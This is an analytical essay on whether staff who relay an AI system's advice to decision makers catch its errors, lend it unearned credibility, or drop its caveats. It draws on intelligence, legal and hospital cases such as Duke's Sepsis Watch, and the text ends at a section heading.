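# Whether human relays between an AI advisor and decision makers reduce or launder its influence

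## What a human relay is and how its effect is measured

A human relay is a person who receives an AI system's advice and passes it, or an account of it, to someone else who decides. Many decision makers never consult an AI system themselves but hear from staff who did. It is an open question in AI governance whether those staff make the advice safer or only make it look safer.

In a hypothetical foreign ministry, an AI system processes several thousand reports and drafts a judgement that a ceasefire will probably collapse within a month. The draft includes two caveats: most of the reports come from one side, and the estimate is rough. A caveat here means a statement of uncertainty, weak sourcing, dissent or limited scope. An analyst edits and signs the draft. A briefer presents it to the minister in four minutes, and the minister orders the embassy staff home. The analyst and the briefer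 are relays between the AI and the minister. The minister is the decision maker, the person with authority to act, and does not consult the AI directly in this case.

The minister could hardly have checked the ceasefire in person. In *AI and expertise*, written under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence work as decision makers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service. When that service uses an AI system, it delegates in turn, and the minister may not know.

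A relay passes an AI's advice to the person who decides, while a user consults the AI and then decides alone. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a British civil servant mentions news reports of one such user, a UK minister who used AI for policy advice. The civil servant also describes a possible future in which analysts verify every AI insight before decision makers see it, and those analysts would be relays.

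A relay also differs from an overseer who can only veto. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as mediating an algorithm's output with the competence and authority to change it. The paper distinguishes supervisory control, in which a person monitors all of the system's decisions or only the low-confidence ones, from advisory control, in which a person evaluates the system's output. In both cases the person has authority over the output, which a relay may lack. The analyst in the ministry can neither order nor forbid an evacuation, but chooses the wording the minister will rely on to decide.

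The analyst is a user while making up their own mind about the ceasefire, and a relay once they write up their assessment for somebody else. The large literature on how users respond to AI advice therefore applies fairly directly to the first link of the chain, from the AI to the analyst, but much less well to the second, from the analyst to the reader.

### Chains already in use

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also announced AI "coworkers" that will be built into the agency's analytic platforms. They will "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the agency's rules for sound analysis. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and a hurried reader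 may read little else. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) adds that humans would remain in the process. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to have coworkers in all of the analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

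Semafor described the report as written with no human involvement, which would mean that no analyst stood between the system and the finished text. The other two outlets reported only that AI generated it, and none of the three named its subject or its readers. The coworker plan, by contrast, keeps the analysts but has them pass on judgements that a machine helped to draft, which would turn much of the agency's analytic workforce into relays.

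The CIA has since continued to acquire technology. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a speech of 30 June, the agency's director counted nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and promised "smart risks" (Ratcliffe, 2026). He also said that only people can decide which path to follow. That statement leaves open who drafts what the decision makers read. President Trump's AI memo for the national security agencies does not resolve this either. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the guidelines did not directly answer how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires.

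In one older chain, the CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises large volumes of open-source material for analysts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. In another, hospital nurses relay sepsis alerts to physicians.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, circulates some products that no person has touched, in contrast to advice passed on by a human relay. Frank Whitworth, speaking as its director, said that these products carry the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth named combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president among the people who need to know this. The provenance of the claim (the record of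 where it came from, including whether an AI produced it) is therefore printed on the product.

### What a relay can do to advice

The analyst can block, delay, correct, shorten or reword the AI's judgement, or add evidence to it. The analyst can also choose whether to name the AI as the source. In practice, most relaying combines several of these.

Intelligence officers in the Dutch police show how the mixture can change over time. The police had introduced a learning algorithm to predict where crimes would occur, and assigned the officers to explain its outputs. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, found that officers meant to play a supporting role increasingly steered police action. A later account of Dutch predictive policing, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, uses 31 months of fieldwork to trace the steps. The officers began as messengers,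 became interpreters, then curators who chose what to pass on, and finally substituted their own judgements for the algorithm's predictions. The shift began because they could not see how the algorithm reached its results, so they had nothing to translate. Fieldwork of this kind can establish that relays gained power over the message, but finding out whether police managers ended up with better predictions would require a comparison with actual crimes.

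Rewording can make advice sound more or less certain. Virginia Leavell and Paul Leonardi studied two urban planning organisations in the western United States that used the same AI-powered simulation, UrbanSim, to project the effects of policy changes 20 years ahead. They conducted 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports that planners at one site emphasised the model's fine detail, showed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Planners at the other limited the detail, used plainer charts and presented the model as subordinate to their own judgement. Two sites are too few to show how common either approach is, but they do show that the tool does not determine how certain its output sounds to an audience.

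A relay may leave out the AI source without intending to hide it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, interviewed people across the British intelligence assessment bodies and found general agreement that most finished products need only state that AI was used. They thought some uses need no label, such as when AI only helped to corroborate a source. They reasoned that the analyst remains responsible for weighing the system's error rates. One interviewee also worried that a detailed description of a tool could lead decision makers to give it too much weight.

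That reasoning holds if the analyst actually weighs the advice. Laundering here means passing on AI advice so that it gains credibility or loses its visible origin without anyone having checked it. An analyst who signs an AI draft unread has laundered it, while one who tests every line and then omits mention of the AI has not, even though the two documents may be identical.

### Why less influence is not always better

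The AI's influence is how far the decision differs from what it would have been without the AI's advice. A relay who reduces that influence can make decisions worse. Advice can be persuasive but false, or true but unpersuasive, and a relay who weakens all of it equally weakens the good advice too. Suppose an AI system is right in nine cases out of ten and the minister, unaided, in seven. If the relay blocks all the advice, the minister makes up to two fewer correct decisions in every ten.

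Inaccurate advice can persuade people about as often as accurate advice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants received advice from an AI adviser of low, medium or high quality. When they did not know the quality, they could not judge it from the advice itself, and they switched to the AI's answer about equally often for all three. Once the researchers disclosed the quality, participants relied less on the low- and medium-quality advisers and just as much as before on the high-quality one. A relay who passes on the advice without disclosing the adviser's quality would put the decision maker in the same position as the participants who were not told it.

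A relay should therefore stop or correct wrong or manipulative advice and let sound advice through. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws the same distinction for users, treating following bad advice and ignoring good advice as separate errors that a person has to avoid at the same time.

### The measures

Most of the available tools come from the judge-advisor framework, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The usual procedure has three stages. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants first read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and finally predicted again.

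The simplest measure is the following rate, the share of cases in which the final decision agrees with the advice received. It is easy to collect but can be misread, because people often agree with advice they did not need. If a decision maker already agrees with the AI in 70 of 100 cases and switches to its answer in 9 of the other 30, the following rate is 79%, but the advice changed only nine decisions. Many researchers therefore also report the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer (here 9 out of 30, or 30%).

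For numerical judgements there is the weight on advice, which divides the shift towards the advice by the distance to it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the minister first puts the chance of collapse at 20%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 30%, the minister has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the minister ignored the advice, and 1 means the minister adopted it outright. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave the recommendation of a company's AI an average weight of 0.38.

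*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the distance between them is then zero. It also repeats a common rule of thumb that a weight of about 0.5 is rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. That weight averages the two opinions, which is poor guidance when one is known to be much better than the other.

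Measuring an AI's influence through a relay requires more than one baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make their own prediction and consults the AI before deciding. The second assumption fails for the minister, who does not consult the AI. Researchers would have to record the analyst's view before the analyst sees the AI's draft, and the minister's view before the briefing.

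Suppose an analyst's own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 60%. The analyst moves halfway and reports 45% to a minister, who starts at 20%, gives the analyst's report a weight of 0.8 and ends at 40%. Without the AI, the analyst would have reported 30% and the minister would have ended at 28%, so the AI's influence is 12 percentage points. The weight on the AI's figure is 0.4, which is the analyst's weight on the AI (0.5) multiplied by the minister's weight on the analyst (0.8). A researcher who ignored the analyst would calculate a weight of 0.5, because the minister moved half the distance from 20% to the AI's 60%. That would credit the AI with part of the effect of the analyst's own opinion.

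Two more rates are needed to separate good influence from bad. The catch rate is the share of wrong advice that the relay stops or corrects, and the wrongful blocking rate is the share of sound advice that the relay stops. Suppose an AI system gives 80 sound pieces of advice and 20 wrong ones, and a relay stops 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the sound ones. The catch rate is 60%, the wrongful blocking rate is 10%, and the share of wrong advice among what gets through falls from 20% to 10%. A catch rate alone is little evidence that a relay can tell wrong advice from sound, because a relay who stopped half of all advice at random would have a catch rate of 50% but leave the share of wrong advice at 20%.

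The measured effect also depends on which errors the researchers plant. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Relays may therefore reliably catch absurd advice but miss wrong advice that fits what they already think, so a fair test needs both kinds of error.

Terminology in this field is unsettled. According to the survey *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), when a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and ends up right, some researchers call this appropriate reliance and others call it "beneficial over-reliance". The survey found little work on which of the competing views is valid across domains. It is therefore safer to compare studies by what they counted than by the terms they used.

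The last measure is the share of caveats in the original advice that reach the decision maker. If the AI's draft has five and the minister hears two, the share is 40%. This count is crude, partly because caveats can be absorbed into a rating. Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts reduce a model's technical metrics to two dimensions, accuracy and historic consistency, and then to a single confidence rating, which informs the standard probability terms that ministers read. A researcher has to decide in advance how to tell whether a caveat absorbed into such a rating has survived, perhaps by asking the decision maker what could make the judgement wrong. The count also misses doubts that the analyst did not write down. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst weighs "do not travel with the document".

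### The ideal experiment

To isolate the relay's effect, researchers would randomly assign comparable decision makers to receive the same advice in one of three ways: directly from the AI and labelled as such, from a relay who names the AI as the source, or from a relay who does not. The cases would have known answers, some of the advice would be wrong, and every decision maker would record a first judgement before receiving any advice.

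The difference in following rate between the first two groups is the added authority, meaning how much more often decision makers follow the same advice when a person delivers it. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of hiding the source. Researchers would calculate both separately for sound and wrong advice, because a relay who raises the following rate only for sound advice helps decision makers.

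There is some reason to expect a gap between the second group and the third. In a tabletop exercise run by Hughes and colleagues, senior British officials examined AI-derived insights much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. The exercise involved only one group, so it suggests the direction of the effect but not its size. If the finding is right, a relay who wants a judgement accepted has a motive not to mention the AI's role in it.

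*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) is a precedent for comparing named and unnamed sources, although its participants read the advice as text, without a relay. Some participants learned whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and others did not. The researchers told the uninformed participants that a human and an AI author were equally likely, because they expected people who heard nothing about the source to assume a human author. An experiment on relays should leave participants free to make that assumption. A minister who hears a judgement from a trusted briefer will probably make it too, and the third group is there to measure its effect on the decision.

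In this first version, the relays must follow a script so that only the messenger changes and not the content. A second version would let relays block, correct and reword the advice as they would at work. It would measure how often they catch bad advice, how often they wrongly block good advice, and how often caveats reach the decision maker. It would also need a comparison group whose relays never saw the AI's advice, because a good briefing from an unaided analyst may be useful by itself, and that benefit should not be attributed to the AI.

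## The three views of what relays do

Writers on human oversight, intelligence work and organisations hold three main views of what happens when a person relays an AI's advice to someone else. The filtering view is that relays stop bad advice. The laundering view is that they lend credibility to advice nobody has checked. The information-loss view is that, whatever else they do, they leave out much of what the decision maker would need to judge the advice. Most of these writers were discussing officials with a veto, operators in control rooms or managers with subordinates rather than relays, so their arguments need some adjusting to fit the analyst and the briefer in the ceasefire example.

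### Relays as filters

The simplest argument for relays is that they know things the AI does not. The analyst may have a contact on the side of the conflict that most of the reports leave out, or may remember that the same sources wrongly predicted a collapse last spring. The analyst can also spend a day on a judgement that the minister will hear about for four minutes, and so may catch errors that the minister would miss.

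Relays also work under professional rules. American intelligence analysts, for instance, must explain how certain they are, describe the quality of their sources and consider alternatives. A minister can also question a briefer, who has a reputation to lose and will have to brief the minister again.

A further argument is that relays limit the system's power to persuade. In conversation, an AI system can answer each of the minister's doubts as it comes up, for as long as the minister keeps talking. A briefer who brings a finished judgement gives the minister the system's conclusion without that exchange. Someone still has to talk to the system, but that person's job is to doubt what it says.

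Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act turns similar reasoning into a legal duty. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the law's other requirements. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

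Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, particularly with systems that supply information or recommendations for people to decide on. Relays get their advice from this kind of system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check is useful when the two people make different mistakes, so it adds little if both tend to trust a match the system reports with high confidence.

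European data protection law contains an older version of the idea. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues report that some legal scholars justify human intervention by appealing to human dignity, and that one describes it as "an antidote to machine error". Another reason applies mainly to public offices, since citizens cannot switch to another government while they wait for a mistake to be corrected. An official who deals with them directly can take account of unusual circumstances before the decision, whereas an automated system gathers such corrections only afterwards.

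The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, but intelligence services insist on a human role anyway, as the CIA did when it announced its AI coworkers. An analyst's signature is supposed to mean that a named person has adopted the judgement and can defend it.

All of this assumes that relays can catch wrong advice, which requires independent evidence, time to use it and enough standing to object. Article 14 gives its overseers the power to disregard the system, but a nurse who passes a sepsis alert to a physician may have no authority to suppress it. Lack of evidence can be a harder problem than lack of authority. If the analyst has read only the reports that the AI summarised, the analyst's agreement adds little to the AI's judgement, yet the minister may count it as a second opinion. This is called false corroboration, in which one source is mistaken for several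 because it arrives by several routes.

### Relays as launderers

Critics of oversight rules suspect that most human checking is nominal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are unable to do the oversight these policies require. If that is right, the policies are harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid asking whether it should use the tool at all. The public gets a "false sense of security", and when something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the vendor and the agency to front-line staff.

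Green's objection extends to the stronger wording that some legislators prefer. An opinion piece Green co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), warns against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to algorithmic harms. One reason is that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green said in remarks reported by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes, and submit both to public review before adoption. A supporter of filtering could accept the demand for evidence before adoption, since it amounts to measuring the catch rate before relying on it.

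A reviewer who catches nothing might make a tool more acceptable partly because people give credit for the reviewer's presence. Yurrita and colleagues showed 223 participants descriptions of a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an AI as more able and more benevolent than an AI working alone, although they had read only a description and had seen no sign that the human had corrected any errors. But they were imagining themselves as the people affected by a decision, and a minister may give less credit for a reviewer's presence. Two earlier studies that the paper reviews found no significant difference in how fair people thought the two arrangements were.

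#### Agency laundering

Philosophers have given "laundering" a more exact sense. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham start with an imaginary university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the authority to do it but would rather avoid the anger of colleagues who teach it. So the chair picks a committee whose members want the subject gone and gives them the decision. When the colleagues complain, the chair says it was the committee's decision.

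On their definition, a person launders agency when five conditions hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The person ensures that a go-between, which may be a process, another person or an organisation, has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. The person openly or implicitly credits the go-between's actions with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
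4. By doing so, the person obscures how far they themselves caused what happened.
5. As a result, the person fails to account adequately for events they are responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair who also wants the subject gone and expects a committee to abolish it, but who appoints one out of a real commitment to governing the department democratically. Colleagues who ask this chair the reason for the committee can get a true answer. The first chair wanted a particular result and set up the committee to stop anyone from asking why.

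A minister could do the same with a relay. Suppose the minister has already decided, for domestic political reasons, to bring the embassy staff home, and asks for an AI-assisted assessment framed to make a collapse look likely. When members of parliament object, the minister refers them to the analysts. The minister is the launderer, and the analyst and the AI are go-betweens.

This hides the minister's part in the decision. The more common worry is that relays hide the AI's part, and a criminal case that Rubel and colleagues discuss shows how close the two worries are. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS classified Loomis as high risk, and the judge imposed a sentence in the maximum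 range. The judge mentioned the scores but said that Loomis's conduct and history supported the same conclusion.

Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not agency laundering, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court held the trial court responsible for the sentence and required it to have independent reasons. They also raise the possibility that the judge was confabulating, sincerely offering personal reasons for a conclusion that had come from COMPAS. The judge's explanation would then have concealed the tool's influence. An analyst could, in good faith, conceal an AI's influence from a minister in the same way, by reading the AI's draft, finding it convincing and then writing up reasons the analyst seems to have held already.

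People can also trust a tool on one claim because it is credible on another. Houston's school district used scores from a proprietary system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss, and defended the system as a reliable measure of students' progress. But measuring progress doesn't show how much a teacher contributed to it, and the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. Rubel and colleagues treat this as agency laundering by the district. The case also applies to relays, because administrators could describe the tool's strengths truthfully and still mislead people about what its scores meant.

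#### The moral crumple zone

The same arrangement affects who takes the blame later. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term to describe how responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's cases the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

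Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had left a troublesome filter in service for weeks, and earlier testing had left other valves closed. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission described failures throughout the system but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

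A relay's signature can attract both the credibility involved in laundering and the blame that Elish writes about. It reassures the minister before the evacuation, and if the ceasefire then holds, people can blame the analyst who signed for a mistaken evacuation. Supporters of filtering can answer that accountability ought to work this way, since an analyst who expects the blame will check the draft more carefully. That is a fair reply where checking is possible, but the operators at Three Mile Island had no water gauge, so more fear of blame would not have helped them check the water level. An analyst who cannot see how an AI reached its estimate is in a similar position.

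#### Relays who believe what they pass on

Relays can launder an AI's influence without intending to. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, warned in June 2026 that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. Generative models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Analysts who include the models' coherent explanations and confident language in the work they share may pass on an illusion of understanding.

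Pfaff thinks the AI's influence begins before there is a draft to check. An analyst who asks an AI system how to approach the ceasefire gets a framing of the problem and a list of options, and will tend to look for errors within that framing. A draft about whether the ceasefire will collapse within a month may be entirely accurate and still distract from a slower danger. Hurried analysts may also accept the content uncritically. Analysts' role shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging the AI's interpretation of it.

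The warning applies even to good systems. An analyst who finds no errors in fifty drafts has good reason to trust the fifty-first, but also has less practice at finding errors in it. Pfaff still thinks the problem is manageable, and recommends separating the AI's contributions from the analyst's, describing the prompts used, requiring dissent and keeping audit logs. This is much more disclosure than the people interviewed by Hughes and colleagues thought necessary.

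The laundering view depends on the minister being influenced by who delivers the advice and being unable to see how much of it the analyst checked. If the analyst marked which sentences they had tested, their signature would be far less misleading.

### Relays as a source of lost information

An honest and competent relay can still leave the decision maker badly informed. *Organizations* (March and Simon 1993, first published in 1958) calls the process uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The next person cannot easily go back to the evidence, and so has to judge the conclusions mainly by how far they trust the sender. March and Simon saw that this gives the sender power, because everyone further along will act on the facts the sender supplies.

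The theory is much older than AI advice and does not depend on deceit or misplaced trust. In the ceasefire example, the AI might estimate a 60% chance of collapse, give or take 15 points. The analyst writes that a collapse is probable. The briefer, with four minutes and three other subjects to cover, tells the minister to expect one. Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the minister has no way of knowing that the AI's range went as low as 45%.

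Losses of this kind compound. If each hand-off preserves a share *s* of the caveats, and losses at each stage are independent, the share left after *n* hand-offs is *s* to the power *n*. With 70% preserved each time, three hand-offs leave 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the minister would hear three or four of the original ten caveats. Losses may not be independent, however, because briefers under pressure may all drop the same complicated caveats. Those would be almost certain to disappear, while a short and memorable one could survive any number of hand-offs.

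With an AI in the chain, the first absorption happens before any person is involved. The system reduces several thousand reports to a page, so the analyst receives conclusions instead of the documents earlier analysts received. The analyst can still open the reports, but the ministry bought the system because there were too many to read. Adding a careful relay at this point does not recover what the summary left out unless the relay knows where to look.

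One remedy is to require that caveats be passed on with the advice. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required any presentence report containing COMPAS scores to include warnings about the tool's limitations. Rubel and colleagues note that the developer had made clear that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. Loomis's judge referred to the scores anyway, so even a well-known caveat may not restrain the person it is meant for.

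#### The case for leaving things out

A busy leader may reply that relays are supposed to leave things out, because a minister who read every source and qualification would not decide anything in time. This argument also owes something to Herbert Simon, whose work on administration began from the limits of what one person can know and think through. Organisations partly overcome these limits by dividing the work, but this saves no time if everyone rechecks everyone else's evidence. On this account, the analyst helps the minister by absorbing uncertainty.

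Simon may have trusted organisations too much. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) calls his book on administration "surprisingly positive" about how organisations collect information and make decisions, and considers that confidence misplaced, given failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular caveat. Suppose the minister would bring the staff home if the chance of collapse were above 20%. The 15-point margin of error doesn't affect that decision, because even the low end of the estimate, 45%, is well over the threshold, so the briefer helps the minister by omitting it. The draft also warned that most of the reports come from one side. If reports from the other side could bring the estimate down to 15%, omitting that warning might change the decision. A good relay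 would cut the margin and keep the warning about sources, but this requires knowing roughly where the minister's threshold lies and how far each caveat could move the estimate. On the information-loss view, relays usually lack this knowledge and instead cut caveats that are long or awkward.

### The four questions that divide the views

The three views make different predictions about what researchers would find if they followed AI advice along a chain.

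| Question | Filtering view | Laundering view | Information-loss view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do relays catch errors? | Yes, and they let most sound advice through | Rarely | Those close to the evidence catch some; later ones catch few |
| Does a human messenger add authority? | Yes, but checking earns it | Yes, for wrong advice as much as for sound | Little, if the wording stays the same |
| Do caveats survive? | The important ones do, and relays add others | The AI's role tends to drop out | Few do, and fewer with each hand-off |
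| Does the AI persuade the relay first? | Seldom | Often | Sometimes, but caveats disappear either way |

The laundering and information-loss views both predict that someone like the briefer will catch few errors, but for different reasons. In the laundering view, the briefer is too busy or trusts the machine too much, so more time and better training should raise the catch rate even at the end of the chain. In the information-loss view, the briefer lacks the evidence needed to spot errors, so rest and more time will not help, but access to the original reports might.

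A rise in the following rate when a person delivers the advice would not settle much by itself. Supporters of filtering expect it too, because they think decision makers are right to trust someone who checks. A better test compares advice that a relay has tested with advice that a relay has only forwarded. If ministers give both the same extra weight, they are responding to the messenger rather than the checking, as the laundering view predicts. On the information-loss view, relayed advice is more persuasive because its caveats have been dropped, so an experiment that kept every caveat should find little or no added authority.

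Researchers who count caveats would need to count mentions of the AI's role separately. Relays who want to hide that role don't have the same motive to hide the margin of error, since mentioning it makes them look careful. So if laundering is the main problem, mentions of the AI's role should disappear sooner than other caveats. If the main problem is a lack of time, "an AI drafted this" is short enough to survive, and the long explanation of why the sources are lopsided will be cut first.

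The fourth question affects the answers to the rest. A relay whom the AI has convinced has little reason to look for errors and will tend to regard the caveats as clutter. Such a relay can also vouch for the advice sincerely, so a minister's skill at spotting evasive briefers won't reveal the problem. The hope that relays shield decision makers from a persuasive system therefore depends on relays being harder to persuade than the people they brief. Their expertise is a reason to expect that, but they also spend far more time with the system than the minister would, which gives it more opportunity to persuade them.

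## Whether hospital and call-centre staff stop wrong AI advice

Hospitals have been putting nurses between prediction models and physicians for about a decade, and they often learn within hours or days whether a warning was right. This makes them a good place to study how often people catch wrong advice, which the filtering view depends on. Most of the published results are from before 2025, and the models produced a risk score or a coloured flag rather than a written argument. The results are therefore dated as evidence about today's AI systems, but they are among the few detailed records of what people do with a machine's warning before they pass it on.

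Nurses can filter a model's warnings by thinning out false alarms, so that a larger share of the warnings reaching the physician are right. They can also judge a single case, noticing that a particular warning, or the treatment it calls for, is wrong for a particular patient. Suppose a model issues 100 warnings, of which 20 are right, and a nurse drops 40 of the false ones. The share of right warnings rises from 20% to 33%, and the physician gets 40 fewer calls. The nurse may have used a simple rule, such as skipping patients who are already on antibiotics, without knowing which of the remaining warnings are false. Software could apply the same rule. Judging a single case is harder to automate because it usually takes evidence that the model did not have.

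### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. Physicians can treat it if they catch it early, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, fit many other illnesses. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina first tried pop-up warnings in its electronic records. For some high-risk patients the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, according to Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. The hospital's next system, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018 with a nurse in the middle. The chain had five steps:

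1. Every hour, a deep-learning model used each patient's records to calculate how likely the patient was to develop sepsis within four hours.
2. An iPad app showed patients who scored above 60% on red cards and those who already met the criteria for sepsis on black cards.
3. A rapid response nurse, whose usual job was to help with patients who were getting worse, monitored the app from another part of the hospital and phoned the emergency physician about every red or black card.
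4. The physician decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
5. The nurse recorded the decision in the app and, if the answer was yes, followed up until the treatment was complete.

The physicians did not see the app. Only 20% of the warnings at the 60% threshold were right, so a nurse who followed the instructions would raise four false alarms for every real case. A score of 60% evidently did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, although a physician who heard "high risk" on the phone might well have assumed a chance close to that. The protocol gave the nurse no step at which to drop an alert and forbade the nurse to diagnose or treat sepsis independently, so the relay, as designed, would stop none of the false alarms. Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, nevertheless describe the nurse as screening the alerts.

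In practice, the nurses also began opening the patient's chart before they phoned, which the designers had not planned. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 and found that nurses often waited to call about a high-risk patient until more results had appeared in the record. This probably spared physicians some false alarms, but it also shortened the head start that was the model's main advantage. Sandhu treats the delays as a risk to patients that training or a better workflow should address. The programme later stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This rule reduces the number of calls and requires little judgement from the nurse.

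Physicians still judged individual cases. One nurse told Sandhu that when a physician was not worried about sepsis, the nurse did not argue, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Deferring is sensible for someone who has never seen the patient, but it also means that the nurse would rarely challenge a physician who had dismissed a correct warning.

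#### Winning physicians over

Elish, the anthropologist who wrote about moral crumple zones, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society. They called much of what the nurses did "repair work", because the new system had upset relationships that then needed mending. Nurses do not normally phone senior physicians to suggest a diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm. The nurses learned to group several patients into one call, avoid shift changes and ask whether it was a good time to talk.

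Physicians sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED for *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The developers had not built in explanations, and some staff supplied their own. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched the records for keywords. A doctor advised coworkers to trust the model because it was probably smarter than clinicians. A relay who repeats such an explanation launders the warning, even in good faith. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience.

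The chart review is harder to classify. Sarro said that the nurses gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". A nurse who reads a chart to defend a warning will notice different things from one looking for reasons to drop it, but the physician hears an equally well-informed summary either way. The nurses did not hide the machine's role, though. In the sample call that one of them described to Sandhu, the nurse says they are calling "from Sepsis Watch" and then mentions the patient's cough and the tests already done.

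Some warnings may only have repeated what the physician already thought. One physician told Sandhu that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If the model did give weight to the order, the warning that the nurse passed on reflected the physician's own suspicion and only appeared to confirm it independently.

Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care, but it is unclear how much the nurses' filtering contributed. Duke's clinical trial registration, copied in Veeva's *implementation and evaluations of sepsis watch*, lists 32,003 patients and no comparison group. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins's report, Royer (2020) says they wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis fresh in physicians' minds, regardless of the alerts' value. One physician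 in Sandhu's interviews described becoming more vigilant and "just, waiting for their call". If reminders caused most of any improvement, the nurses would have been useful even if they had stopped no false alarms.

### Screening alerts from a distance

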